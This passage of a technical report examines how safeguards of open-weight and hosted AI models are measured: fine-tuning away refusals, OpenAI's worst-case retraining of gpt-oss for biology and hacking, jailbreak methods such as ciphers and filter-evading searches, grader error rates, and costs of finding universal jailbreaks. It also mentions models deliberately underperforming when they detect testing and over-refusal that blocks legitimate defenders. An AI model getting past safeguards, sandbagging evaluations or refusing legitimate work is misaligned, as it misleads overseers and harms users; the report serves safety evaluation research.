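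The usual reply is that the cost and skill required still matter, and both do vary. Sixty-four examples were enough for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, while 300 million tokens of relevant text did not restore what O'Brien and colleagues had filtered out. Larger models also need more hardware. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to four bits each. An attacker would need at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model, and more to train it. A hobbyist can't do that at home, although a small company could rent the hardware.

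This reply is weaker for popular models, because novices can wait for someone else to upload an altered copy. Making alteration expensive protects a model for long only if few people have both the means and the wish to alter it. Data filtering has an advantage here, because anyone restoring the filtered knowledge must first assemble the dangerous material, which is harder than collecting a few dozen harmful requests and answers.

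The objection also depends on developers already knowing the result. A developer who trusts a defence's published results may release a model it would otherwise have withheld. If a test before release shows that removing the refusals costs a hundred dollars, the developer should judge the release as though the model had no refusals.

Accidental damage is an even better reason, because the people who cause it aren't trying to remove the safeguards. After fine-tuning on harmless data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.35 for harmfulness on average, compared with 0.85 after malicious attacks. CRL, a defence that did almost nothing against malicious attacks, lowered the score after harmless fine-tuning to 0.26. A bank or hospital that adapts a model will usually check whether it has become better at its job, but may not think to check whether it still refuses dangerous requests. If the developer publishes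 the tamper test with the weights, these organisations can easily run it on their own version before anyone uses it.

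## Measuring what a model can do with its safeguards removed

Most tamper tests of open-weight models have succeeded in removing the models' refusals. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. A developer who accepts this also has to determine, before publishing weights, how much the model could help someone cause serious harm once its safeguards have failed.

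The release decision then depends on what the model can do rather than on what it refuses to do. Measuring this requires elicitation, which means trying to get the model to perform as well as it can. For open-weight models, elicitation includes removing refusals, training the model for the harmful task and connecting it to tools.

OpenAI did all of this to gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights in August 2025. The model is weak by current standards, but OpenAI's study is still the best one to learn from, and Thinking Machines Lab credits it as the framework for its own tests.

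### How OpenAI retrained gpt-oss

OpenAI criticized the developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, for estimating harm by how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates reveal little about a model that attackers will alter, so OpenAI simulated an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of more than a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further.

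OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The company first rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero, and with mild tuning the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

OpenAI then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology version learned to search the web as it reasoned, because a browser had substantially raised earlier models' scores on biology tests. Its training material included public question sets, data that OpenAI had built with specialists, and laboratory procedures with mistakes that OpenAI's o3 model had inserted for gpt-oss to find. The hacking version practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It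 worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web. OpenAI blocked sites that contained solutions so that the model could not raise its score by looking up the answers.

### Biology results

OpenAI used four main biology tests and compared the scores with those of human experts.

| Test | What it asks for | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of making a biological weapon | About 20% | Above the baseline |
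| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for a single strong expert | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | The error in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Below the baseline |
| TroubleshootingBench | The error in an unpublished procedure | 36.4% | Below the baseline |

The released model scored zero on the Gryphon questions because it refused to answer them. After retraining, it scored higher than the experts. Testing only the released version would not have shown how well the model could answer them.

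OpenAI compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model that it had already judged to be below the level of serious concern. It used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker could get from a hosted model through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful task into innocent questions. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other three tests. On four further tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. OpenAI's summary that gpt-oss "underperforms" o3 is therefore true of its own tests but slightly overstates the gap across all eight.

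Fine-tuned gpt-oss had a small lead over other open-weight models. It was about level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. On the Gryphon questions, its score was within the margin of error of all three competitors, including Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. It was clearly ahead only on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned the competitors, so their worst-case scores would probably have been higher and the lead smaller. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little risk.

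However, the same scores would have made gpt-oss look like more of an advance a few weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the testing, after SecureBio had compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek.

The study also reports a less encouraging result on data filtering than O'Brien and colleagues did. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not cut in this way, and found no noticeable difference in biology scores. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect of filtering depends on how a developer does it. Halving a dataset still leaves the model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the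 dangerous subject altogether.

### Hacking results

Training gpt-oss for hacking made very little difference. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and according to the model card it was three points below o3's. On five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attack without hints.

OpenAI tried other ways to raise the score. It trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions from a stronger model, and it had gpt-oss propose several next steps and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

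Removing refusals could add little, because the original model had never refused these tasks. The browser didn't help much either. The model didn't try to use it in 74% of runs, and found something useful with it in only 4%. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to the model's general weaknesses as an agent, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the biology and hacking results and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the "High" level in either field. OpenAI published the weights and says the study contributed to that decision.

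### What would have counted against release

OpenAI defines High capability as a significant increase in existing routes to severe harm. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help that they couldn't get elsewhere and that enables them to create known biological threats. OpenAI's rules require safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from models with High capability. An attacker can remove the safeguards from published weights, so a High rating would have left OpenAI with very little basis for releasing gpt-oss.

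No published score marks where High begins. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI and reviewed the study's methods, explains that this matters because the judgement that models like o3 and gpt-oss were below High depended heavily on one skill, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The older o3 model had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, which tests this skill. OpenAI had better evidence on the skill by the end of the review. It had corrected a version of ProtocolQA that overstated performance, and TroubleshootingBench measured much the same ability with procedures that were not online. Fine-tuned gpt-oss fell short on both tests.

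METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It considers that OpenAI carried out five of these, including training on material closer to ProtocolQA and separating refusals from failures. The unresolved one was to set clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not tell METR what the thresholds were or how it had registered them. So outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored below human experts, but not that OpenAI fixed its standard before seeing the scores. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, makes the same criticism of the industry, that developers measure safety privately against standards they set themselves.

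The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was wise. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations made by all the outside reviewers combined.

### How a worst-case test can fall short

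OpenAI's test was severe in one respect, because OpenAI had better training software than almost any attacker would. Its training data was much weaker. OpenAI concedes that the dataset was fairly small and covered the relevant skills incompletely. For example, the hacking data included no real software flaws that were still unknown to the software's developers. A criminal group or government with its own specialists could collect better data over a year than a company can in the weeks before a launch.

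The assumed budget is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that the attacker could not train a comparable model. According to the model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. At a rental price of $2 an hour, a rough assumption, that comes to about $4 million, well within a seven-figure budget. An attacker with that much money may lack the expertise to build gpt-oss, but could afford to train it further on a very large collection of biology papers. OpenAI did not try this and lists it among the ways its test may have understated the risk. The comparison with o4-mini is only indirect evidence that restoring the missing data would not bring quick gains.

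The threat statement also excluded some plausible routes to harm. METR's example is a biology start-up that does major retraining for legitimate reasons and publishes the result. The start-up would have more resources than OpenAI's simulated attacker and no wish to cause harm, but anyone could download its improved model.

OpenAI also tested with fairly simple tools, and the published model might be able to do more with later ones. OpenAI gave its agents only a browser or a terminal, but cites research in which agents did better with software that tracks their progress and delegates parts of a task to other agents.

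Benchmarks also measure real harm only indirectly. Most of OpenAI's biology tests ask harmless questions about steps likely to slow an attacker down. A model can answer them well and still be of little use to someone who can't culture a virus, and a written test doesn't measure how well a beginner would carry out the advice. Low scores are somewhat more informative than high ones, provided the elicitation was good. OpenAI applies this reasoning to its hacking exercises, where success would not have proved High capability but failure strongly suggests that the model lacks skills it would need.

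A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, for example by giving worse answers than it could. Reinforcement learning gives some protection, but only on tasks similar to those used in training, because it rewards the model for its best work on them. OpenAI does not include this problem in its list of limitations. Before releasing its Inkling model, Thinking Machines Lab had an outside organisation, Apollo Research, test it for evaluation awareness and sabotage. Evaluators can also compare the model's performance on dangerous tasks and on harmless ones of similar difficulty. An unexplained drop on the dangerous tasks would suggest that the model is deliberately underperforming.

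### Signs of weak elicitation

A low score can come from an incapable model or an inadequate test, and the test records often help show which. An inadequate test is easiest to spot when a large share of the failures are refusals, as with gpt-oss on the Gryphon questions. For this reason, METR asked OpenAI to report refusal rates before and after the fine-tuning.

Scores that keep rising as the model gets more attempts are another warning sign, and METR also requested plots of this. On one type of biology test, OpenAI had the model answer each question several times and took the most common answer, which made no difference. On hacking tests, OpenAI mainly measured the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. From the shape of the curve, it estimated that 367 attempts would raise the score on professional challenges to 75%. It argues that needing so many attempts would deter attackers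 who have to stay unnoticed on a live system. But attackers searching published code for flaws on their own computers don't have to stay unnoticed, so the 12-attempt score is too low for them.

OpenAI treats the hacking model's trouble with time limits and tools as evidence that it was not a very capable agent. That is plausible after so much training, but better software around the model can prevent these kinds of failure. An evaluator who sees many of them should fix the easy problems, such as a confusing time limit, and run the test again before concluding that the model lacks the skill.

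Small changes in the setup sometimes change scores substantially. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, scores were 5–10% lower without a short formatting instruction that Z.ai recommends. The instruction added no mathematical knowledge, so the lower scores understated the model's ability. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that its own installation of the model worked properly. An evaluator who can't match the developer's scores on ordinary tests has little reason to trust low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities.

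CAISI limits how much text or how many messages a model may use on each task, which keeps comparisons between models fair. However, a limit that suits a comparison may be too low for a worst-case estimate. If many runs end because the model reached the limit, the evaluator should raise it.

### Filters off, refusals on

Government institutes turn filters off when they measure capability, because blocked questions make a model seem less capable than it is and distort any comparison with an unfiltered open-weight model. CAISI did this with Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 when it compared them with GLM-5.2.

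CAISI tested the models with their trained refusals in place and did not test any versions with the refusals removed. Its capability scores are therefore minimums. When safety training led a model to refuse a task or perform it below its ability, the score fell just as it would have if the model had been unable to do the task.

Refusals probably lowered GLM-5.2's hacking scores only a little, since the model refused none of the ten exploit tasks in CAISI's separate safeguard test. They may have lowered the American models' scores more. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points on the full set of exploit tasks, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8 and 57% for Mythos Preview. If trained refusals lowered the Claude models' scores, the real gap in ability is wider than the gap in scores.

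The loss is more serious in biology, where safety training tends to be strictest. CAISI's test of sensitive biology questions measures whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answers are accurate. It can't show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone who had removed its refusals.

A tester can run a model both with and without its refusals and report the higher score on each test. This addresses a reasonable argument for leaving refusals on, which is that removing them can damage the model, and a tester who does it badly may record a lower score than the original model would have got. The tester needs no permission to remove refusals from an open-weight model, but for a hosted model the institute has to ask the developer for a helpful-only version.

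### Worst-case tests since gpt-oss

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, ran a similar test before it published the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. It fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then measured their abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. The altered models were comparable to existing open-weight models and gave no extra help towards causing harm. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

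As Thinking Machines Lab describes it, this test was less demanding than OpenAI's. The company trained the models to comply but does not mention training them to be better at harmful tasks. It reports conclusions without scores, and it had not yet published the conditions under which it would withhold a model. It did consider some factors that benchmark scores don't measure, such as whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound would make dangerous help easier to use.

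OpenAI later published gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned to classify text under a written policy. The model's technical report refers to the original worst-case study. Relying on that study is reasonable for a specialised model built on weights that were already public, but a more capable successor would need a new test.

| Developer and model | Published evidence on dangerous capability |
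|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | Results after removing refusals and training for biology and hacking |
| Thinking Machines Lab, Inkling (2026) | Conclusions from tests after removing refusals |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Exploit scores with and without data filtering, but not after malicious fine-tuning |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 (2026) | None of its own on hacking or safeguards, according to CAISI |

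The table leaves out Google, Meta, Nvidia and Amazon, which also publish weights, so it doesn't show how common such tests are. The review by Paskov and colleagues covers far more releases and suggests that thorough evaluation is rare.

The missing tests matter more now than they would have in 2025. The gpt-oss study's results were reassuring partly because the model could not complete any of the simulated network attacks. UK AISI has since rated Kimi K3.1 Pro, which people can already download and retrain, as comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in hacking ability. OpenAI had warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. It also warned against judging each release only by how far it exceeds the last one, because a series of small increases could add up to a dangerous level without any single release appearing to add much risk.

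## Judging whether an attack has succeeded

Tests of safeguards and dangerous abilities both require deciding which responses count as harmful help. The simplest rule is to count every response that isn't a refusal. Some early benchmarks did this by searching for phrases such as "sorry". *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) points out that this fails when a model refuses in its first paragraph and complies in its second.

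The rule also fails in the other direction. A model may agree to help and then give advice too general to be useful, answer a different question, get the facts wrong, or turn the request into something harmless. Timm and colleagues gave their labellers the example of an attacker who wants a program to flood a website with traffic and instead gets a working page for stealing passwords. The labellers had to mark this as a failed attack because the attacker didn't get what they wanted. That makes sense when measuring how reliable a jailbreak is, but a developer would still want to know that the model produced the page.

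### Ways to grade a response

| Method | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Whether an answer is accurate and useful | They are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree |
| Model graders | Whether thousands of responses comply | Their errors vary with the model and the attack |
| Answer rubrics | Whether a response contains particular harmful content | A good answer may use a method missing from the rubric |
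| Keyword detail | How specific a response is | The right terms can appear in a procedure that wouldn't work |
| Completed agent tasks | Whether the result works | Few tasks outside computing allow an automatic check |

A rubric lists what a harmful answer to a particular request would contain. For FORTRESS, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each of 500 adversarial prompts, and a panel of language models answered them for every response. Timm and colleagues produced their rubrics more cheaply by collecting ten answers to each request from a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and having the same model extract the important content. They counted only the harmful items. Rubrics made this way may repeat DeepSeek's mistakes, and a better answer that uses a different method may score badly.

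CAISI reports the share of responses that its model graders rate as fully compliant, and the share of request-specific keywords that each response contains. The second measure showed that GLM-5.2's jailbroken answers had lost detail.

Hacking tasks allow a more direct check. ExploitBench, which CAISI used to test GLM-5.2 as an agent, awards points for 16 achievements, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. A program can verify each one, so the score doesn't depend on how convincing the model's explanation sounds. Nothing comparable exists for a written laboratory procedure, because someone would have to carry it out to test it.

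### How much the choice of grader matters

Most published success rates come from model graders, and two studies from 2026 suggest that many of these graders are unreliable. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) gave the same 596 responses to four graders and compared their verdicts with the majority view of three people. One grader was a classifier trained for the task, and the other three were small chat models given a short instruction. The success rates below follow from the error rates Gao reports.

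| Grader | Attack success rate on the same responses |
|---|---|
| Human majority | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% |

The chat models were also easy to fool. When Gao put one sentence of refusal before an otherwise unchanged harmful response, they reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. The classifier almost never did, although an attack that used its weights could still defeat it. Larger graders with better instructions would probably do better than these three. But readers can't tell from a success rate alone which kind of grader produced it, so Gao recommends that researchers check their grader against human labels and publish its error rates.

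Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found mostly the opposite error. They attacked four open-weight models and had people label 6,642 responses that one automated grader had marked as harmful. People agreed with the grader in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. On a balanced subset, four other graders did little better than chance. These cases were unusually hard because the selection had already removed the plain refusals that any grader would recognise, so the result doesn't mean that graders are wrong half the time in ordinary use.

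False positives matter for attacks that make many attempts and count a success as soon as the grader flags one response. If a grader wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, 100 harmless responses have a 90% chance of producing at least one false success. One of the attacks that Schwinn and colleagues tested makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before they corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. Adding graders helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because the graders were often wrong about the same responses.

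### How FAR.AI checked its graders

Timm and colleagues used three graders, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and counted an attack as successful only if the response passed all three.

| Grader | What it scores, from 0 to 1 | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | How fully the response helps with the harmful request | 0.75 |
| Relevance | How well it addresses what the attacker wanted | 0.75 |
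| Rubric | The share of the listed harmful content it contains | 0.5 |

The rubric's pass mark is lower because each rubric lists more than a useful answer needs. Requiring three passes reduces false alarms but gives the graders three chances to reject a real success.

To measure these errors, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand. Of these, 400 came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, split about evenly between those the graders had passed and those they had rejected. The other 200 were a random sample from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which the attacks had rarely broken. A second person also labelled a fifth of the responses. The two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. None of the labellers was a specialist in the weapons concerned, so they could judge whether an answer was specific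 enough for an expert to assess, but not whether it was correct.

The graders and the labellers initially disagreed on 84 responses. Reviewers labelled these again without seeing the earlier verdicts, and changed 18 of the human labels. After that, the graders agreed with people on 89.0% of the responses. They judged 2.3% of the failed attacks to be successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. Relabelling was worthwhile, but it could only improve the graders' results, because nobody rechecked the 516 responses on which graders and people had agreed.

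A miss rate of 23.6% can change whether an attack counts as a universal jailbreak. Suppose an attack works on 60 of the 72 requests in a domain, or 83%. The graders would count about 46 successes, or 64%, which is below the 75% that Timm and colleagues require. For the graders to count the necessary 54, the attack would have to work on about 71 requests. The graders missed a third of the successes in biology, so they would count only about 48 even if an attack worked on every biology request.

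If testers know both error rates, they can correct for them:

true success rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate − miss rate)

For the attack above, this gives (0.64 − 0.023) ÷ (1 − 0.023 − 0.236), which is 0.83 again. But the correction works only if the error rates come from similar responses, and here they may not. Against Grok 4.5, 385 of the expert's attacks passed the threshold, which would have been very unlikely if the graders had missed nearly a quarter of each attack's successes. The graders probably miss few successes from some attacks and many from others. The 23.6% miss rate also depends on the even split in the sample. People found 58 successes among the 206 Gemini and Grok responses that the graders had rejected, so in a large run where the graders reject most responses, the overall miss rate would be higher.

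Grader errors don't change the finding that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are easy to jailbreak. The graders would credit an attack that never worked with about two successes in 72 requests, or about five in chemistry, where false positives were most common. The ranking of the two models is also fairly reliable, since the graders missed similar shares of successes from Gemini (24.7%) and from Grok 4.3 (23.0%), the predecessor of Grok 4.5. But the jailbreak counts are probably too low, and comparisons between domains are less certain. The graders missed a smaller share of successes in cyber (11.4%) than in biology, which makes protection in biology look better relative to cyber than it is.

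The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to assess. After the second round of labelling, the 200 responses from their predecessors contained no successful attacks, so the team couldn't measure how often its graders miss successes from those models. People initially labelled five GPT-5.5 responses as successes that the graders had rejected, but the reviewers reversed all five labels. When graders report no successes, testers should have people read the rejected responses that came closest to passing.

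### The jailbreak tax

A response can pass all three of FAR.AI's graders and still be wrong, because none of them checks accuracy. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed that this can matter a great deal. Few people can check an answer about weapons, so they used harmless questions with known answers and made models refuse them. They instructed or trained some models to decline questions about mathematics or biology. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded arithmetic problems in sinister terms to trigger the model's own refusals, and used versions about unicorns and potions as a control. They then jailbroke the models and checked whether the answers were correct.

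The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that is lost:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

The second accuracy covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answers, so refusals don't count as mistakes. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 45% has a tax of 50%.

The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, varied widely among the eight types of jailbreak. Llama 3.1 70B lost more than 90% of its accuracy on school mathematics under PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced accuracy very little. An attack's success rate did not predict its tax, and larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones.

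Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported more worrying results for newer models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models using five sets of science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Nineteen of the jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, which the stronger models were better at decoding. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that searches for text that gets a request past the filters, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. On 25 harmful biology prompts, the attack evaded Anthropic's filter at least 92% of the time.

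The two studies differ in their attacks as well as their models. Zhu and colleagues left out attacks written by another language model, including PAIR and a similar method, which were among the most damaging in the earlier study. A stronger model can decode a cipher, but it may not be able to recover a detail that a rewrite has distorted. So the tax has probably shrunk for many attacks but not disappeared for all of them.

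The jailbreak tax also depends on the task. Jailbroken Claude models lost more performance on reasoning questions than on recall questions. In a preliminary test with longer research tasks, nine jailbreaks reduced the score of a helpful-only Opus 4.6 by 40% on average. Timm and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the tax disappears as models improve, which overstates the finding. However, they are right that a developer can't rely on the tax for protection, and Zhu and colleagues give the same advice for safety cases.

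Testers can measure how much accuracy a model loses under a successful jailbreak by applying the same jailbreak to harmless questions from the same field. They can then report that loss beside the success rate. This assumes that the loss is similar on harmful questions, which nobody has shown. For agents, testers can check whether the finished work does what the attacker wanted.

Even an accurate answer may give an attacker little they couldn't have found elsewhere. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow, and argue for measuring it in studies with people. A trial would compare people who use the model with people who have only conventional tools. Running one for each of 1,500 attacks is impractical, but a developer could do it for the few that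 matter most. Without such a trial, a high attack success rate shows that people can get past the safeguards, but not how much harm would follow.

### Scoring the request as well as the response

The choice of requests also affects what a success means. Without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 complied with 15 of FAR.AI's 180 technical requests, which state no purpose, but with none of its 180 openly malicious ones.

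Specialists rated each technical request on whether it made scientific sense, how harmful it was beyond any legitimate use, and whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing its substance. They disagreed about chemistry and explosives, which leaves some doubt about what a success in those domains means. Timm and colleagues also asked the four target models to classify the requests, and the models called all but one of the 360 harmful. This is weak evidence that the requests are harmful, because the team recorded a model's answer as "harmful" when it refused to classify a request. Combining the two kinds of request helps more, because an attack that works on all 36 requests of one kind in a domain must still work on at least 18 of the other kind to count as universal.

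A set of test requests should also show whether a model refuses too much. Knight and colleagues paired each adversarial prompt with a harmless one on the same subject, so a model couldn't get a good overall result by refusing everything. They left out offensive hacking because they couldn't set an objective threshold for harm or distinguish it from legitimate work.

Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, studied 2,390 interactions from a student cyber-defence competition and concluded that a single prompt rarely shows whether the user is attacking or defending. Anthropic writes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authority. It expected to block high-risk requests of this kind in Fable 5 until it had better ways to give access only to trusted users. If a grader counts such a block as a success for the safeguards, the results leave out the harm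 to defenders whose requests were blocked.

Scale AI's *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) scores the prompt and the response separately. Graders score the prompt before they read the response, because a prompt looks more malicious when the response is dangerous than when it is harmless. They ignore cover stories, such as a claim to be a professional tester, and score what the user asks for. They then score the response by what the user would still have to supply. Someone who gets an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while someone who gets working code only has to find a target.

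The two scores determine how serious the finding is. If the model supplies a working scanner, the finding is medium-level when the user wants to check their own software, but critical when the user has named a victim. This is more informative than a single pass or fail, but it relies on what users say about themselves. An attacker who claims to own the target would get a lower severity score for the same code.

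Oathout and colleagues also report results for six models on 1,849 single-message prompts. The worst, an open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 44% of them, while every closed model stayed below 16% and the best two stayed below 1%. A language model graded the answers, so its errors may explain differences of a few points, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 44% to 1%.

Graders score longer conversations as a whole, because attackers often split a job into parts that look harmless. If three partial answers add up to a working tool, Oathout and colleagues treat the model as having supplied it, even though a grader reading each answer alone might have judged all three safe.

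## Measuring robustness by success rate, effort and cost

After graders decide which responses count as harmful help, the tester has to summarize thousands of verdicts in a few numbers, and the choice of measure can greatly change how robust the models appear. In November 2026, Gray Swan held a public contest in which people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Only 2.8% of the messages broke a safeguard, but that amounted to 157,308 breaks, and 1,179 of the 4,508 participants managed at least one.

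Testers mainly use seven measures.

| Measure | Formula | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | Successful attempts ÷ all attempts | Whether an attacker who keeps trying will succeed |
| Success within k attempts | Requests answered at least once in k attempts ÷ all requests | Whether the provider would allow k attempts |
| Success of the best attack | Highest success rate of any single attack | How many attacks the tester tried |
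| Universal jailbreaks | Number of attacks that work on at least a set share of requests | How many are near-copies of each other |
| Expert hours | Working time until the first universal jailbreak | How skilled and how lucky the experts were |
| Queries | Candidate attacks tried × queries per candidate | Time spent designing the attacks |
| Dollars | Queries × price per query | Labour, tools and lost accounts |

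### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success. This is a realistic figure, since Gray Swan gives 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. With p = 0.01, an attacker has a 99.3% chance of at least one success in 500 attempts, and about a 50% chance in 69.

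The formula can be badly wrong if the attempts aren't independent. For example, a model might always answer 1% of harmful requests and never answer the other 99%. The attack success rate per attempt would also be 1%, but repeating every request 500 times would still produce answers to only 1% of them.

Real models fall in between. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, gave 15 open-weight models 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and ran each request five times, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. The least resistant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs. If the runs had been independent, it would have complied at least once with about 95% of the requests. The actual figure was 68.3%, because it refused many requests every time. Across all 15 models, average compliance rose from about 15% in a single run to 28.8% at least once in five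 runs.

Testers should therefore measure success within k attempts by repeating each request, because they can't reliably calculate it from the success rate per attempt. Timm and colleagues did this with their plain requests, counting a model as compliant if any of ten tries succeeded. But repeating a request word for word is a weak attack, and nobody in Arena's test followed up on a refusal.

Attackers also differ. Participants in Gray Swan's contest sent an average of about 1,260 messages each, and 74% of participants never succeeded. Almost all would have succeeded if every message had had the same 2.8% chance. Some of those who failed probably gave up after a few messages. Those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each, so the overall rate is a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do. The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Gray Swan counts each message, so a jailbreak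 that takes ten messages to set up adds ten attempts to the total.

A hosted provider can limit the number of attempts by banning accounts. If it bans each account after five attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 4.9% chance per account. An attacker who wants a 99% chance of success needs 459 attempts, or 92 accounts. That would deter most individuals, but the calculation assumes that the provider notices every failed attempt. It also assumes that the attacker does all the trial and error on the provider's system, when they could develop the attack on an open-weight model first.

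The chance of success can also fall as an account attracts suspicion. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so a tester with a trusted account would measure a higher success rate than a flagged attacker would get. The tester should measure both rates, because an attacker with a new account starts out unflagged.

### The best attack and the number of universal jailbreaks

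An attacker who combines methods can succeed more often than the best single attack does. If ten attacks each work on a different tenth of the requests, each has a success rate of 10%, but an attacker who tries all ten gets every request answered. A report should therefore give both the best attack's success rate and the share of requests that at least one attack got answered.

The best attack's success rate can rise but not fall as testers try more attacks, so a figure for the best of 31 attacks isn't comparable with one for the best of 1,500. The curves from CAISI's automated hijacking tests avoid this problem. They also show the median and spread of the five searches, which gives some idea of how much luck was involved.

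A count of universal jailbreaks likewise means little without the number of candidates tested. Timm and colleagues found 63 against Grok 4.5 among 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, or about one in 16. Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 5% and 8%. This rate applies only to their collection of techniques, and a collection with more useless techniques would have given a lower rate for the same model.

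Each jailbreak also counts once, whether it works in one domain or all five. Most of the random jailbreaks were universal in a single domain, while the expert's were more likely to work in three or more. This matters to developers because one fix might stop a broad attack in every domain, while several narrow attacks may each need their own.

### FAR.AI's cost to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI also measures robustness by how much an attacker would spend on queries, on average, before finding a universal jailbreak. Its headline figures are $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One candidate in 16 worked against Grok 4.5, so $58 comes to roughly $3.65 per candidate tested.

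The $58 estimate covers jailbreaks that are universal in any of the five domains. An attacker usually wants help in one particular domain, and the study's appendix gives higher estimates for individual domains. They range from $102 in chemistry to $206 in cyber for Grok 4.5, and from $307 in chemistry to $581 in cyber for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model had a universal jailbreak in biology.

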